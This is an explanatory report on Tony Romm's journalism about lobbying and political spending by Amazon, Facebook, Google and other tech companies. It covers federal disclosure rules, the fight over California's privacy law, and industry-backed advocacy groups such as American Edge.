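# Tony Romm's reporting on tech industry lobbying and political spending in Washington

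## Romm's career and what US law makes lobbyists disclose

Tony Romm is an American journalist who covered technology policy for Politico, Recode and The Washington Post until July 2021. He then moved to economic policy, first at the Post and from March 2025 at The New York Times. Many of his technology stories are about the money that Amazon, Facebook, Google and their allies spent in Washington to resist new rules on privacy, competition and online content. Federal law requires companies to disclose only part of that spending in official filings, so reporters need documents or inside sources to find the rest.

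### From Politico to The New York Times

Romm spent about seven years at the political news organisation Politico, where he helped launch the Morning Tech newsletter and became a senior technology reporter. Chris Roush (2016), in *Politico names tech reporter, hires energy and financial services reporters from Bloomberg*, printed the staff memo announcing Romm's move to New York that September. His new beat was national technology policy, in Silicon Valley as well as Washington. Roush writes about business journalism for the website Talking Biz News, and the newsroom memos he posts there supply most of the dates in Romm's career.

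In March 2017 Romm joined Recode, a technology business site owned by Vox Media, as senior editor for policy and politics. Recode's editor, Dan Frommer, told staff that the site's growth plans had not included the job before Donald Trump won the presidency (Roush, *Recode hires data editor, politics and policy editor*, 2017). Romm left for The Washington Post, where he started as a technology policy reporter on 20 February 2018. According to the announcement in Roush's *Washington Post hires Recode's Romm to cover tech* (2018), his job was to document how companies such as Apple, Facebook and Google dealt with government.

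He left the technology beat gradually. During 2020 he helped cover the economic damage of the pandemic, and from early 2021 he followed the stimulus bill and the infrastructure negotiations in Congress, while still contributing to technology stories such as Twitter's ban on Trump. In July 2021 the Post formally named him congressional economic policy reporter. In the memo that Roush (2021) posted as *Romm named economic policy reporter at Washington Post*, his editors singled out his exclusives on state and federal antitrust inquiries into Facebook and Google, the secretive use of automated text messages in the 2020 presidential campaign, and the investigation of Facebook by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law. The FTC was investigating Facebook over Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained the data of tens of millions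 of Facebook users.

In April 2023 the Washington Post created a new position for Romm, Washington accountability reporter, starting on 1 May. His job was to find out what happens to a law and its money after the president signs it. He had already led a 2022 series on pandemic aid, the Covid Money Trail, and would now also cover the regulators of finance and technology, according to the memo in Roush's *Washington Post's Romm joining economics team* (2023). Roush (2025) reported in *NY Times hires Romm to cover economic policy* that the New York Times had hired him as an economic policy correspondent, starting on 10 March 2025.

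Editors write such memos to welcome or congratulate a colleague, so they are good evidence for dates and job titles but not for how much a story mattered. The technology stories the editors praised were mostly scoops about investigations, fines and mismanaged public money, and none of the memos names a story about lobbying budgets. Evidence that Romm's lobbying coverage was influential has to come from the stories themselves and from what other reporters later did with them.

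### The Lobbying Disclosure Act

Congress passed the Lobbying Disclosure Act in 1995 and amended it in 2007, partly in response to the scandal around the lobbyist Jack Abramoff. The act requires registration and disclosure but does not limit lobbying. The Congressional Research Service's *The Lobbying Disclosure Act at 20* (2015) explains that lawmakers have preferred this approach to restrictions because the First Amendment protects the right to petition the government.

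A person is a lobbyist under the act only if they are paid by a client, make more than one "lobbying contact" for that client, and spend at least 20 per cent of their time for that client on lobbying over three months. A company with such a person on its staff must register once it expects to spend more than $16,000 on lobbying in a quarter. For an outside lobbying firm, the threshold is $3,500 in a quarter from a single client. Officials adjust these amounts for inflation every four years, most recently in January 2025. The thresholds make no difference to a company the size of Google, but the definition of a lobbyist can. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025) gives the example of a law firm with two lawyers working for one client. One spends 15 per cent of her time for the client on lobbying and speaks to officials. The other spends 25 per cent of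 his time for the client on lobbying but speaks to no officials. Neither meets the definition, so the firm need not register for that client, however much the client pays.

A lobbying contact is a spoken, written or electronic communication to a member of Congress, congressional staff or a senior executive official about legislation, regulation, a federal programme or contract, or a nomination that needs Senate confirmation. Research and planning in support of such contacts also count as lobbying activity. Once a company has registered, its spending total must therefore include work by people who are not lobbyists. If a chief executive flies to Washington to press officials on a contract, the total includes the plane ticket and a share of the executive's salary.

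The U.S. Senate's *Definitions* page reproduces the act's long list of exceptions. Testimony to a congressional committee is not a lobbying contact, nor are speeches, articles or other material that a company distributes to the public through the mass media. Written comments in a public rule-making are also exempt, as are communications with an agency about a law enforcement investigation that the agency itself is running. Because of this last exception, which bears directly on Romm's beat, Facebook's lawyers were not legally lobbying when they argued with the FTC over the Cambridge Analytica inquiry. The company did not have to list those conversations, so a reporter who relied on the filings alone would have missed them.

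Registered companies and firms file a lobbying disclosure report, which tells Congress what they spent on federal lobbying, or earned from it, and on which issues. They file every quarter, within 20 days of its end. A company files one report for its own operation, and a lobbying firm files one for each client. The public can search them all online. Each report contains:

- a good-faith estimate of the total, rounded to the nearest $10,000 if it is $5,000 or more
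- general issue codes and the specific issues, with bill numbers where there is a bill
- the houses of Congress and the federal agencies that the lobbyists contacted
- the names of the lobbyists who worked on each issue area

The form has no entry for the position a company took, which senators or officials its lobbyists met, or how the total divides among the issues. Suppose a company reports $4 million for a quarter and lists a privacy bill among thirty other subjects. A reader can tell that its lobbyists worked on the bill, but not whether they wanted it passed, weakened or defeated, or whether the work cost $10,000 or $3 million. A reporter needs a public statement, a document or a source to write that the company lobbied against the bill.

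Advertising is another large omission. In an example from the U.S. House of Representatives' guidance, a corporation that wants a bypass around a city hires one firm to help write a lobbying plan and another to place advertisements urging residents to contact their representatives. The corporation reports what it paid for the plan but not for the advertising. Most gifts to outside groups are also left out. Registrants and their lobbyists file a second report twice a year on contributions of $200 or more to federal candidates, party committees and the funds that politicians run to support one another, along with certain payments in honour of officials. Neither form has a separate line for a company's general grant to a think tank or an advocacy group.

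Adding or comparing the totals, as Romm did for the largest technology companies in January 2020, also requires care. A company must count the fees it pays to outside lobbying firms, and those firms report the same fees as income, so adding the two counts the money twice. Companies can also choose between two accounting methods. Under the act's own method, a company leaves out its lobbying of state governments and its appeals to the general public. If it elects the tax code's definition instead, it must include both. Two companies with identical operations in Washington can therefore report different totals, though each must keep to one method for a whole calendar year.

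Within these limits the figures seem fairly sound. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, tests a sample of reports every year. GAO's *2025 Lobbying Disclosure* (2026) draws on 101 quarterly reports, for which auditors asked the filers for supporting papers. It estimates that filers could document their income or expenses for 94 per cent of all reports, and that about 2 per cent of those reports were off by $10,000 or more. About 22 per cent of reports may have failed to properly disclose a lobbyist's earlier post in Congress or the executive branch. The law does not require the auditors to look for lobbyists who never registered, or to judge whether the reports capture all the lobbying that took place, so their work has little bearing on how much goes unreported.

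Estimates of undisclosed lobbying are rough. LaPira, a political scientist at James Madison University, calculated that organised interests spent about $6.7 billion on lobbying the federal government in 2012 but disclosed only $3.3 billion, and that there was about one undisclosed lobbyist for each disclosed one. The estimate is old and depends on assumptions about people who file nothing, but the gap itself is not in doubt. Reported federal lobbying revenue passed $5 billion in the first year of Trump's second term, according to Bloomberg Law's *Social Media 'Unlobbyists' Sway Powerful But Dodge Disclosure* (2026). That sum largely excludes public relations, polling, paid grassroots campaigns, social media influencers and former lawmakers who advise clients on strategy without registering.

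### Four routes for a company's money

A company that wants to influence Washington can spend through its own lobbyists, a trade group, a super PAC or a social welfare nonprofit, listed here roughly from most to least visible.

A company's spending on its lobbyists, whether on staff or at a hired firm, is the easiest to trace. If a company pays a lobbyist to discuss an antitrust bill with Senate staff, its quarterly lobbying disclosure report includes that money in the total and lists the bill and the Senate.

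A trade group is an association, funded by member companies, that lobbies for their shared interests. The act treats the association, not its members, as the client. If a company pays a dollar in dues and the trade group spends 40 cents of it on federal lobbying, the company must ask for that share and add the 40 cents to its own total, which doesn't separate it from other spending. The trade group reports the lobbying under its own name. It has to identify a member as an affiliate only if the member puts more than $5,000 a quarter into the lobbying and actively helps direct it, and in most such cases the group can list its members on its website instead. The filings therefore show what the trade group lobbied on but not which member asked for it.

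Super PACs are political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, including corporate money, as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. They emerged after the Supreme Court's *Citizens United* decision of 2010 and a related case. The Campaign Legal Center's *PACs, Super PACs and More* notes that they may not give money to candidates or parties, or take it from federal contractors. If a company gives money to a super PAC, its name appears in the committee's public filings with the Federal Election Commission, which makes the money easier to trace than trade group dues. But the named donor may be an organisation that collected the money from somebody else, and the Congressional Research Service's *Super PACs in Federal Elections* cautions that the filings do not necessarily reveal the original source.

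That intermediary is often a social welfare nonprofit, a group that is tax-exempt under section 501(c)(4) of the tax code. According to the IRS, such a group must work mainly for the general welfare of the community. Lobbying for that purpose may be its primary activity, and it may also take part in election campaigns as long as they are not its primary activity. It must report large donations to the IRS, but the public generally cannot see who gave them, as Chung (2025) explains in *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)*. Since May 2020, the IRS has not routinely seen the names either, because a Treasury rule lets these nonprofits and trade groups report only the amounts and keep donors' names in their own records in case of an audit, according to Inside Political Law's *Reporting Donors' Names to IRS No Longer Required for Certain Nonprofits* (2020).

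Money that a company gives to a social welfare nonprofit for advertisements against an antitrust bill may therefore not appear in any public filing under the company's name. If the nonprofit employs lobbyists, it files lobbying disclosure reports as its own client. If it passes the money to a super PAC, the public filings name the nonprofit as the donor. These rules suit company-funded advocacy groups, which campaign in their own names with money from companies that benefit from their message. When Romm wrote about American Edge in 2020, he could not have found Facebook's backing of the group in a lobbying disclosure report.

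The largest platforms had far more reason to use all these routes after 2016. Russian operatives had used social media to reach American voters in the election that year, and the Cambridge Analytica disclosures of 2018 led Congress and the FTC to examine Facebook's handling of personal data. Democrats increasingly attacked the companies' market power, while Republicans accused them of suppressing conservative views. As a result, by the end of the decade an industry with many allies in both parties faced antitrust inquiries, privacy bills and proposals to make it liable for what its users posted.

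## Stories built on official spending reports

Companies had until 21 January 2020 to file their lobbying disclosure reports for the last quarter of 2019. The next day the Post ran Romm's *Tech giants led by Amazon, Facebook and Google* (2020), which used the new reports to complete a ten-year tally of federal lobbying spending by Amazon, Apple, Facebook, Google, Microsoft, Twitter and Uber. Romm's tally went back to 2010, while most of the stories newspapers run on these reports every January compare one year with the last.

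### Ten years of filings

Romm took the 2019 figures from the companies' own reports. For earlier years, according to Blockcast's repost of *The Technology 202*, the Post's newsletter on technology and politics, he used data from the Center for Responsive Politics, a nonprofit research group that collects the filings in a public database. The seven companies spent nearly half a billion dollars over the decade. Google spent about $150 million, Facebook almost $81 million and Amazon nearly $80 million, together more than 60 per cent of the total.

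For 2019 alone, the companies' totals in the story add up to about $67 million. They divide roughly as follows:

| Company | Federal lobbying, 2019 | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $17 million | 25% |
| Facebook | $16.7 million | 25% |
| Google | $11.8 million | 18% |
| Microsoft | $10.2 million | 15% |
| Apple | $7.4 million | 11% |
| Twitter and Uber together | $4 million | 6% |

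The last row is what remains after subtracting the other five. Google's figure excludes subsidiaries such as the self-driving car company Waymo. Including them would raise it to $12.8 million and leave about $3 million for Twitter and Uber.

Amazon's $17 million figure is the doubtful one. *Tech giants step up lobbying in Washington*, a Bloomberg article published in The Irish Times, used the same filings and put Amazon's spending at $16.1 million. Amazon would have been the industry's top spender that year at $17 million, but at $16.1 million it would have ranked behind Facebook. The Post's newsletter also gave a higher total for Amazon at first, based on the Center's data. Its editors later published a correction explaining that Amazon's own filing already included its cloud business and that Amazon had not been the top spender.

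The most likely cause is double counting, because Amazon Web Services also appears in the data under its own name. For example, a *Client Profile* of Amazon for 2023 lists $17.85 million for the parent company and adds $2.01 million for subsidiaries, including $1.28 million for Amazon Web Services. After the correction, The Markup's *Big Tech's Year of Big Political Spending* (2020) still gave the higher 2019 figure of $16.8 million that December.

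The five largest technology companies together spent $62.2 million. Bloomberg's reporters noted that this was more than the US Chamber of Commerce spent ($58.2 million) and more than twice what the drug industry's main trade group spent ($28.9 million). But the drug industry comparison is between five companies and one association, and the five largest US drug makers spent another $34.7 million themselves. Together, the drug makers and their trade group spent $63.6 million, slightly more than the technology companies, although that figure probably counts some membership dues twice.

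### Counts from other years

Romm had written a similar story a year earlier, in January 2019, which survives in a repost by iPanelOnline. It reported that Amazon, Apple, Facebook, Google and Microsoft had spent a combined $64 million in 2018. Google spent more than $21 million, a company record, and appeared to have outspent every other company in any industry for the second year running. Romm linked the increase to Facebook's mishandling of personal data and to the hearings at which the heads of Facebook, Google and Twitter first testified to Congress. Representative Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, recalled in the story that the industry's message to government had once been "Just leave us alone".

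Recode published at least two such counts while Romm was its senior editor for policy and politics. The first, from July 2017, put spending by Amazon, Apple and Google at about $10 million over three months, according to Wccftech's *Tech Industry Spends Record Sums to Influence President Trump’s Washington* (2017). The second put the year's total for the five largest companies at $50 million, according to Engadget's *Tech giants spent record 50 million lobbying in 2017* (2018). Romm probably wrote both, but this is unconfirmed because neither Wccftech nor Engadget names the Recode reporter. The $50 million figure looks too low for five companies. Their spending rose by a little over 10 per cent to $64 million in 2018, but a rise from $50 million would have been 28 per cent. Recode may have left Microsoft out of its total.

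In January 2021 an unsigned story, *Amazon, Apple, Facebook, Google spend $65 million*, covered the same seven companies as Romm's ten-year analysis. The overlap suggests that he wrote the story, or at least that it used his method, but doesn't prove it. The seven spent $64.9 million in 2020. Facebook, at nearly $20 million, and Amazon, at roughly $18 million, both set records, while Google's spending fell to nearly $8 million.

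### From totals to a narrative

Romm's 2020 story put the numbers in historical context. He wrote that technology companies had once kept out of Washington but spent more as officials scrutinized them more closely after the scandals and investigations that followed the 2016 election. The Post also disclosed that Amazon's chief executive, Jeff Bezos, owned the newspaper.

The filings named the issues each company lobbied on. Google had lobbied on online advertising, the source of most of its revenue, and Amazon on facial recognition, which it was selling to police forces. But in the last quarter of 2019 Amazon also lobbied on postal rates, and Facebook on visas for skilled workers. A company that ships parcels or hires engineers abroad would have these concerns without any scandal. Without a breakdown of spending by issue, nobody can tell how much of Facebook's $16.7 million was a response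 to scrutiny.

Google's build-up in Washington also began well before 2016, with its first lobbyists there hired in 2003. In 2011, the company hired 12 more lobbying firms days after news broke that the FTC was investigating whether it had an illegal monopoly, according to the Tech Transparency Project's *Google ‘Shell Game’ Shields Executive Lobbying from Public View* (2025). This supports Romm's link between scrutiny and spending, but shows it at an earlier date. Another possible explanation is company size. A contributor to ProMarket, a University of Chicago blog on competition and special interests, pointed out that large companies in general start spending on politics once they reach a certain scale. Public Citizen's *Google, Amazon, Apple and Facebook Blanket Washington With Campaign Contributions, Lobbyists* (2019) found that the four companies' lobbying rose from $17 million in the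 2010 election cycle to $105 million in the 2018 cycle. All four also grew enormously in those years, so either explanation could account for the rise.

Google broke the pattern in 2019, when its spending fell by 44 per cent, from $21.2 million to $11.8 million, while the Justice Department and a coalition of state attorneys general were investigating it. The five biggest companies' combined spending fell by 3 per cent as a result, even though the other four all spent more. The total for Romm's seven companies then fell from about $67 million to $64.9 million in 2020, the year the Justice Department sued Google and the FTC sued Facebook. The industry's overall spending did not rise as government pressure grew, although Facebook's and Amazon's did.

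Part of the decline in Google's reported lobbying spending came from an accounting change. In early 2020 the company moved its lobbyists into a subsidiary, Google Client Services, and stopped reporting the cost of lobbying by executives who did not work for the subsidiary. That cost can be large because reportable pay includes stock awards. The Tech Transparency Project calculated that one week of lobbying by chief executive Sundar Pichai in 2022 would have added at least $4.3 million. William Luneburg, a law professor who co-edited a manual on the disclosure rules, told the group that the law does not permit the arrangement. Google replied that it complies fully with the law and attributed the lower totals to causes including the pandemic and a restructuring of its government affairs operation.

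The subsidiary cannot account for the $9.4 million drop in 2019, however, because Google had not yet set it up. The 12 outside firms that Google dismissed had cost only $1.8 million in 2018, so most of the drop must have come from inside the company, and the filings do not include a reason for it.

One possible motive was the press coverage. By the end of 2018, Google's executives were tired of reading that they were the biggest corporate spender in Washington, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Finds Workaround for Lobbying Rules That Omits Big Bosses* (2025). No source ties the later changes to Romm's January 2019 story, but it was the kind of story they disliked. Annual rankings give a company a reason to report less spending, even if it lobbies as much as before.

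### Whether spending measures influence

In the 2020 story, Romm reported critics' view that lobbying helped explain why Congress had not passed tougher laws. One critic, Representative David Cicilline, the Rhode Island Democrat leading the House antitrust investigation, told Romm that the companies were making huge sums under the current system and would work hard to preserve it. *The Technology 202* restated the critics' view as fact, saying the tactic had "already been successful", and credited the claim to Romm.

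Federal privacy law does not fit that claim well. California's privacy law was due to take effect on 1 January 2020 and other states were considering their own, so the industry spent 2019 lobbying for a federal law on friendlier terms. Congress did not pass one, which was a defeat for the companies as well as for the privacy advocates who wanted stricter rules. Amazon also lost a $10 billion Pentagon cloud contract to Microsoft in 2019, although it spent a record amount on lobbying that year, about $6 million more than Microsoft. Amazon blamed interference by President Trump for the loss.

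In *Lobbying and Policy Change*, Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2009) looked for a link between money and results on 98 randomly chosen issues in Washington over four years. They interviewed more than 300 lobbyists, advocates and officials and examined 20,000 lobbying reports. Sixty per cent of the campaigns failed to change policy, and differences in resources explained less than 5 per cent of the difference between success and failure. One reason, according to Pfaff, Baumgartner and colleagues in *"Lobbying and Policy Change" 20 years later*, is that rich and poor groups usually lobby on the same side of an issue. The money is therefore split more evenly between the two sides than a ranking of companies by spending suggests.

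Lobbying can be profitable even when it has little effect on whether a proposal becomes law. Kang (2015), in *Lobbying can have a small effect on policy enactment*, traced 538 energy proposals from bill to bill through Congress in 2007 and 2008. On average, lobbying changed a proposal's chance of becoming law by only 0.05 percentage points, partly because supporters and opponents cancelled each other out. Even without opposition, a group would have had to spend at least $3 million to change that chance by 1.2 points. Yet Kang estimated average returns of 137 to 152 per cent, because the proposals were worth so much to the companies. If a privacy rule would cost a company $10 billion, cutting the rule's chance of passage by one percentage point is worth $100 million, more than Romm's seven companies together spent on lobbying in 2019.

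Lobbying also seems to work better for those who want to stop something. Butler and Miller (2022), in *Does Lobbying Affect Bill Advancement?*, used records from Colorado, Nebraska and Wisconsin, where organisations' positions on individual bills are public. Lobbying predicted a bill's fate, especially when groups lobbied against it. It did not appear to win committee members' votes, but it strongly predicted which bills moved forward. According to Big Think's *Study quantifies the effects of political lobbying on climate policy*, one study estimated that lobbying cut the Waxman-Markey climate bill's chance of passing from 55 to 42 per cent. The bill passed the House in 2009 but died in the Senate.

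This gives Cicilline's view some support, at least on antitrust, where the companies were defending existing law. It also shows why a bill's failure is poor evidence of lobbyists' influence. Baumgartner and colleagues found that Washington has a tremendous bias towards the status quo, so most proposals fail whatever anyone spends against them. To credit the lobbyists, a reporter would need details that spending totals don't include, such as who asked a committee chair to delay a particular bill. The companies also had organised opponents. Hojnacki, Berry and colleagues argue that business does best when nobody opposes it or when its opponents cannot afford to contest every issue.

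Romm's explanation of why spending rose may even be a sign of weakness. Drutman, in *Business of America is Lobbying* (2012), argues that companies reacting to threats from government probably have less influence than companies pushing for changes of their own. He thinks American business as a whole has moved towards pushing for changes, but the technology companies in Romm's story were mostly reacting to threats.

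The totals are more reliable as a measure of effort. In *(When) are lobbying expenditures a good proxy for lobbying activity?*, Thieme compared spending with hours worked in Wisconsin, where organisations report both. A lobbyist generally worked more hours when an organisation paid them more, though Thieme warns that the relationship is uneven. Facebook's 32 per cent increase in spending in 2019 therefore probably reflects more lobbying. Ranking Facebook against Google is less reliable, particularly after Google changed what it reported.

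The spending reports measure only part of tech companies' lobbying effort. Luther Lowe, the policy chief of Yelp, a reviews company that had fought Google over antitrust, responded to the 2019 filings by listing what they left out. His list included money for think tanks and front groups, the companies' large operations in Brussels, and their grants to news organisations.

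## Stories built on documents, insiders and interviews

Lowe's list of what the filings leave out closely matches what the Post was reporting on at the time. In 2019 and 2020, the paper covered a campaign to change a California privacy law, a new nonprofit that Facebook was helping to set up, and a small business council backed by Amazon, Facebook and Google.

### The fight over California's privacy law

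The California Consumer Privacy Act began as a ballot initiative sponsored by Alastair Mactaggart, a property developer. He collected enough signatures to put the measure to voters in November 2018, then withdrew it in exchange for a law, which the legislature passed that June. The deal made the measure easier for companies to change, because California's legislature can amend its own laws by an ordinary vote but generally cannot change a voter-approved initiative without asking voters again. The law would not take effect until 1 January 2020, so its opponents had eighteen months to get it changed. Within days of its passage, Meyer (2018) reported in *We Look Forward to Improvements* that the big technology companies planned to fight back.

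The law lets Californians find out what personal information a business has collected about them, have it deleted, and stop the business from selling it. If a business knows that a customer is under 16, it needs consent before selling their information. A business may not charge people more or serve them worse for using these rights, unless the difference reflects the value of their data. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that campaigned to defend the law, still thought it was too weak. Only the state attorney general can enforce most of it, and a business may sell an adult's data until that person objects.

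Romm's story on the lobbying over California's privacy law appeared in February 2019. The privacy blogger Dissent (2019) reposted its opening in *'There's going to be a fight here to weaken it'*. Romm wrote that the law faced a "lobbying blitz that could water it down" and warned that protections for internet users elsewhere were also at risk. Two months later, The Intercept (2019) reported much the same thing, including the industry's push in Congress for a federal law that would override state laws, known as preemption. Senator Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, had asked, "Are we here just because we don't like the California law?"

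The Post returned to the subject in September, as the legislative session was ending. Romm probably wrote the follow-up, but this is unconfirmed because GigaLaw, a digest of internet law news, summarised it without naming the reporter. By then organisations representing retailers and marketers, as well as technology companies, were seeking sweeping revisions. EFF noted the Post's report that the Internet Association, a trade group whose members included Amazon, Facebook and Google, had spent nearly $176,000 lobbying the California legislature in a single quarter. That is about 1 per cent of what Facebook alone spent on federal lobbying that year.

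The most valuable proposed change was S.B. 753, a bill that would have exempted targeted online advertising from the right to forbid sales of personal information. When someone opens a web page, the site may pass information about them to advertising companies, which use it to decide which advertisement to show. The new law let visitors object to the sale of that information. S.B. 753 would still have let them stop a site from selling a customer list, but not from passing their information to the advertising companies. A second bill, A.B. 1416, would have removed the law's protections for data that businesses disclosed to government agencies.

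Facebook declined to comment to the Post on the Internet Association's campaign, and Google did not respond. The San Francisco public broadcaster KQED reported that the association also campaigned under the name Keep the Internet Free, and observed that companies of all sorts were letting industry groups argue unpopular positions for them. EFF argued that a company should answer for its trade group's lobbying unless it distances itself. That seems too strong as a general rule, since an association with dozens of members can take positions that some of them never asked for. There was better evidence in Google's case, because Bloomberg had reported that the company itself was lobbying for the advertising exemption.

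Dozens of chief executives publicly urged congressional leaders that September to pass a single federal law, arguing in a letter that customers would be confused by rights that changed from state to state. A patchwork of state laws is a real burden for a company operating in all fifty. But a federal law could end the patchwork by setting protections at California's level or well below it, and the letter's argument applies equally to both.

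The law survived the year largely intact. Blum (2019), in *California's consumer data privacy law survives lobbyist blitz, more or less intact*, listed what companies won: a year's delay for some protections covering employment records and dealings between businesses, a broader definition of public information, and the exclusion of data that no longer identifies anybody. EFF and its allies did not oppose these amendments and called them minor. S.B. 753 and A.B. 1416 both failed. Two bills that would have strengthened the law also failed after the industry rallied against them.

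Romm had written only that the lobbying "could" weaken the law, and it did not do so on the main points. This fits what Baumgartner and colleagues found, that most attempts to change policy fail, whoever pays for them. The episode also shows the value of organised opponents and a sympathetic committee, since EFF credited Senator Hannah-Beth Jackson with stopping the industry's bills in the state senate's judiciary committee. In November 2020 voters approved a second initiative from Mactaggart that amended and expanded the law.

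### American Edge

In May 2020 Romm reported that Facebook was working behind the scenes to launch American Edge, an advocacy group that would fight efforts to regulate the technology industry. Boing Boing's *Facebook helps launch American Edge, lobbying group in DC* credits the story to Romm, and the Daily Herald, an Illinois newspaper, reprinted it in full as *Facebook is quietly helping to set up a new pro-tech advocacy group*. Romm relied on three people familiar with the plans, who spoke anonymously because nobody had yet announced the group, and on documents that included incorporation papers filed in Virginia.

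Those papers showed that American Edge formed as a nonprofit in December 2019 and registered a companion foundation in April 2020. Romm explained that the arrangement would let it raise money and buy advertising without having to disclose all its donors. The nonprofit was a social welfare group, but Romm did not say how it and the foundation would divide the work. In similar pairs, the foundation is usually a charity that takes tax-deductible gifts for research and education, while the social welfare group does the lobbying and political advertising.

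The unnamed sources supplied most of the details missing from the papers. They described Facebook as a "critical, primary driver" of the project, though some cautioned that it was not the only one. Two of them named the planned board members: Susana Martinez, a former Republican governor of New Mexico; Chris Carney, a former Democratic congressman; and Bradley Smith, a former Republican member of the Federal Election Commission. Another source expected the group to argue that strict rules for American technology companies would help their competitors, particularly in China. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, had already warned in a speech at Georgetown University about Chinese firms exporting their vision of the internet.

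Facebook spokesman Andy Stone confirmed the company's role in American Edge, telling Romm that it was "leading an effort to start this coalition" and working with a diverse group of stakeholders. John Ashbrook, a Republican consultant advising the coalition, also spoke of diverse stakeholders but declined to name any other corporate backer.

At least one of Romm's anonymous sources seems to have disliked the project, calling it a "fake grass-roots" effort. Readers cannot judge an unnamed source's motives, so it is hard to know how much weight to give that opinion. The sources' factual claims are easier to assess because most of them could be checked later. In the same story, Facebook confirmed its leading role, and all three people named for the board later appeared on American Edge's website as its leaders.

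The prediction about China also came true, but not immediately. American Edge's first advertisement, in August 2020, showed how technology had kept Americans connected during the pandemic and did not mention policy. After the House Judiciary Committee approved a package of antitrust bills in June 2021, the group published a list of five ways the bills would let China win. An advertisement that August showed the flags of China, North Korea, Iran and Russia and asked who would lead the future. Transformer's *Meta-funded group floods Facebook with anti-AI regulation ads* reports that the group later made a similar case against regulating artificial intelligence.

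Tax records then cast doubt on the talk of diverse stakeholders. American Edge's first return, covering December 2019 to October 2020, lists a single donation of $4 million. The Tech Transparency Project compared this with Facebook's statement that it was contributing to the group and concluded in *Funding the Fight Against Antitrust* that Facebook was the sole funder. The project's parent organisation, Campaign for Accountability, announced the finding on 17 May 2022 in a press release, *TTP Investigation*. The Post also reported that month that the $4 million came from Facebook, according to the Washington Examiner's *Facebook secretly funded campaign to kill anti-Big Tech legislation*. Romm had moved to economic policy by then.

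The researchers inferred the donor's name, since the return gives the amount but not the source. The inference is good, but it covers only the social welfare nonprofit. Another company could have given to the companion foundation without appearing in this return. The project also opposed American Edge, and in June 2020 had joined nine other organisations in asking Zuckerberg to shut it down. Public Citizen's *Groups to Facebook* quotes their objection to "an entity that can make Facebook's arguments, but not in Facebook's name".

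Facebook did not take their advice. American Edge's next tax return, mostly covering 2021, showed a $34 million contribution from an anonymous donor. CNBC reported in 2023 that a source, again unnamed, had identified the donor as Facebook, by then renamed Meta, according to The Daily Upside's *Meta Bankrolled Influential Anti-Antitrust Lobbying Group*. Cause IQ, a database of nonprofit tax returns, lists another $31.9 million in contributions for the year to October 2023 but does not identify the donors.

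The $34 million also shows how little outsiders can learn about a group's funding from its advertisements. The Tech Transparency Project counted about $5.4 million in spending on American Edge's television spots, online advertising and newsletter sponsorships through most of 2021. That is less than a sixth of the money the group received, though the two figures cover slightly different periods.

In the first year, American Edge gave grants to eight of the 24 organisations in its coalition. The largest, $25,000, went to the Lexington Institute, a conservative think tank, which published a report on why national security needs a strong technology sector. The National Black Chamber of Commerce received $10,000, and its president later wrote opinion articles praising technology platforms. Facebook had funded the chamber directly from 2015 to 2019 but dropped it from its published list of recipients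 in 2020, the year of the American Edge grant.

These grants are weaker evidence than they appear. The eight add up to $100,000, or 2.5 per cent of the initial $4 million, and several recipients were free-market groups that would probably have opposed the antitrust bills without the money. The Lexington Institute disclosed the funding on the last page of its report. But the grants do undermine Ashbrook's picture of a broad coalition. Four more members received money from Facebook itself, so half the coalition had some financial tie to the company.

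American Edge also commissioned five polls from the research company Ipsos. In one, 81 per cent of voters considered it dangerous for the United States to fall behind other countries in technology. Members of the group's advisory boards quoted such results in opinion articles against regulation. But a voter could hold that view and still want Facebook broken up. In a 2021 poll by Vox and Data for Progress, a left-leaning research group, 59 per cent of respondents supported breaking up the largest technology companies. Each result depends heavily on the question asked, so neither settles what voters wanted Congress to do.

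Another possible objection is that the Post's owner, Jeff Bezos, was then Amazon's chief executive. Amazon faced much the same antitrust pressure as Facebook and competed with it for advertising, so a sceptic could suspect the paper of sparing Amazon or of enjoying a rival's embarrassment. Romm's story disclosed the ownership in the same sentence that reported that Amazon had not responded to questions. Disclosure does not remove the conflict, because an owner's interests could still affect which stories a newspaper pursues, and outsiders cannot easily test that. They can test the story itself, because Bezos's ownership has no bearing on what American Edge filed in Virginia or on what Stone confirmed.

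### The Connected Commerce Council

A story the Post published the following month, in June 2020, also fits poorly with the suspicion that it protected Amazon. The paper reported that Amazon, Facebook and Google were helping to fund a wide range of political groups that took their side in antitrust disputes. One was the Connected Commerce Council, or 3C, a Washington nonprofit that described itself as an advocate for small businesses but counted all three companies as partners, according to ETCentric's *Facing Increased Scrutiny, Big Tech Seeks Political Support*. Romm was covering the subject for the Post at the time, but it is unconfirmed whether he wrote this story.

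The council mattered because critics accused the large platforms of crushing small competitors, and a shopkeeper who thanks Google for her customers can rebut that charge more persuasively than a Google lobbyist. Its president, Jake Ward, opened his testimony to the House Committee on Small Business (*Testimony of Jake Ward*, 2019) by speaking "on behalf of digitally-empowered small businesses nationwide". In a letter to the House antitrust panel in July 2020, Ward (2020) cited research the council had commissioned, which reported that 30 per cent of small businesses would have closed wholly or partly during the pandemic without digital tools.

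That figure may well be right, but it doesn't refute the antitrust case. A shop can depend on Google for its customers and still pay too much for advertising because it has nowhere else to go, and such heavy dependence is part of what worries antitrust officials. Ward worried that small firms would become "collateral damage" in a fight between Congress and the platforms. That would be a fair objection to a bill that disrupted the services they use, but it doesn't show that every antitrust measure would disrupt them.

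The Tech Transparency Project's *Plumbers, Pub-Keepers and Notaries*, published in July 2019, almost a year before the Post's story, called 3C little more than a front for the platforms. In roughly its first year, the council had met more than 50 members of Congress and filed at least seven official comments with regulators. At least six of its key staff and consultants had worked for Google, Amazon or trade groups those companies funded. Ward had previously helped lead the Application Developers Alliance, which counted Google among its members.

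The researchers also examined the electronic file of a comment that the council sent to the Federal Trade Commission in August 2018. Its metadata listed the author as Jonathan Potter, a communications strategist with a long working relationship with Google. The comment quoted several small businesses without naming them, including one whose "a-ha moment" came from playing around with Facebook. Such metadata shows whose computer or account probably produced a document, but not whether the businesses existed or meant what they were quoted as saying. Because the businesses were unnamed, the commission had no simple way to check.

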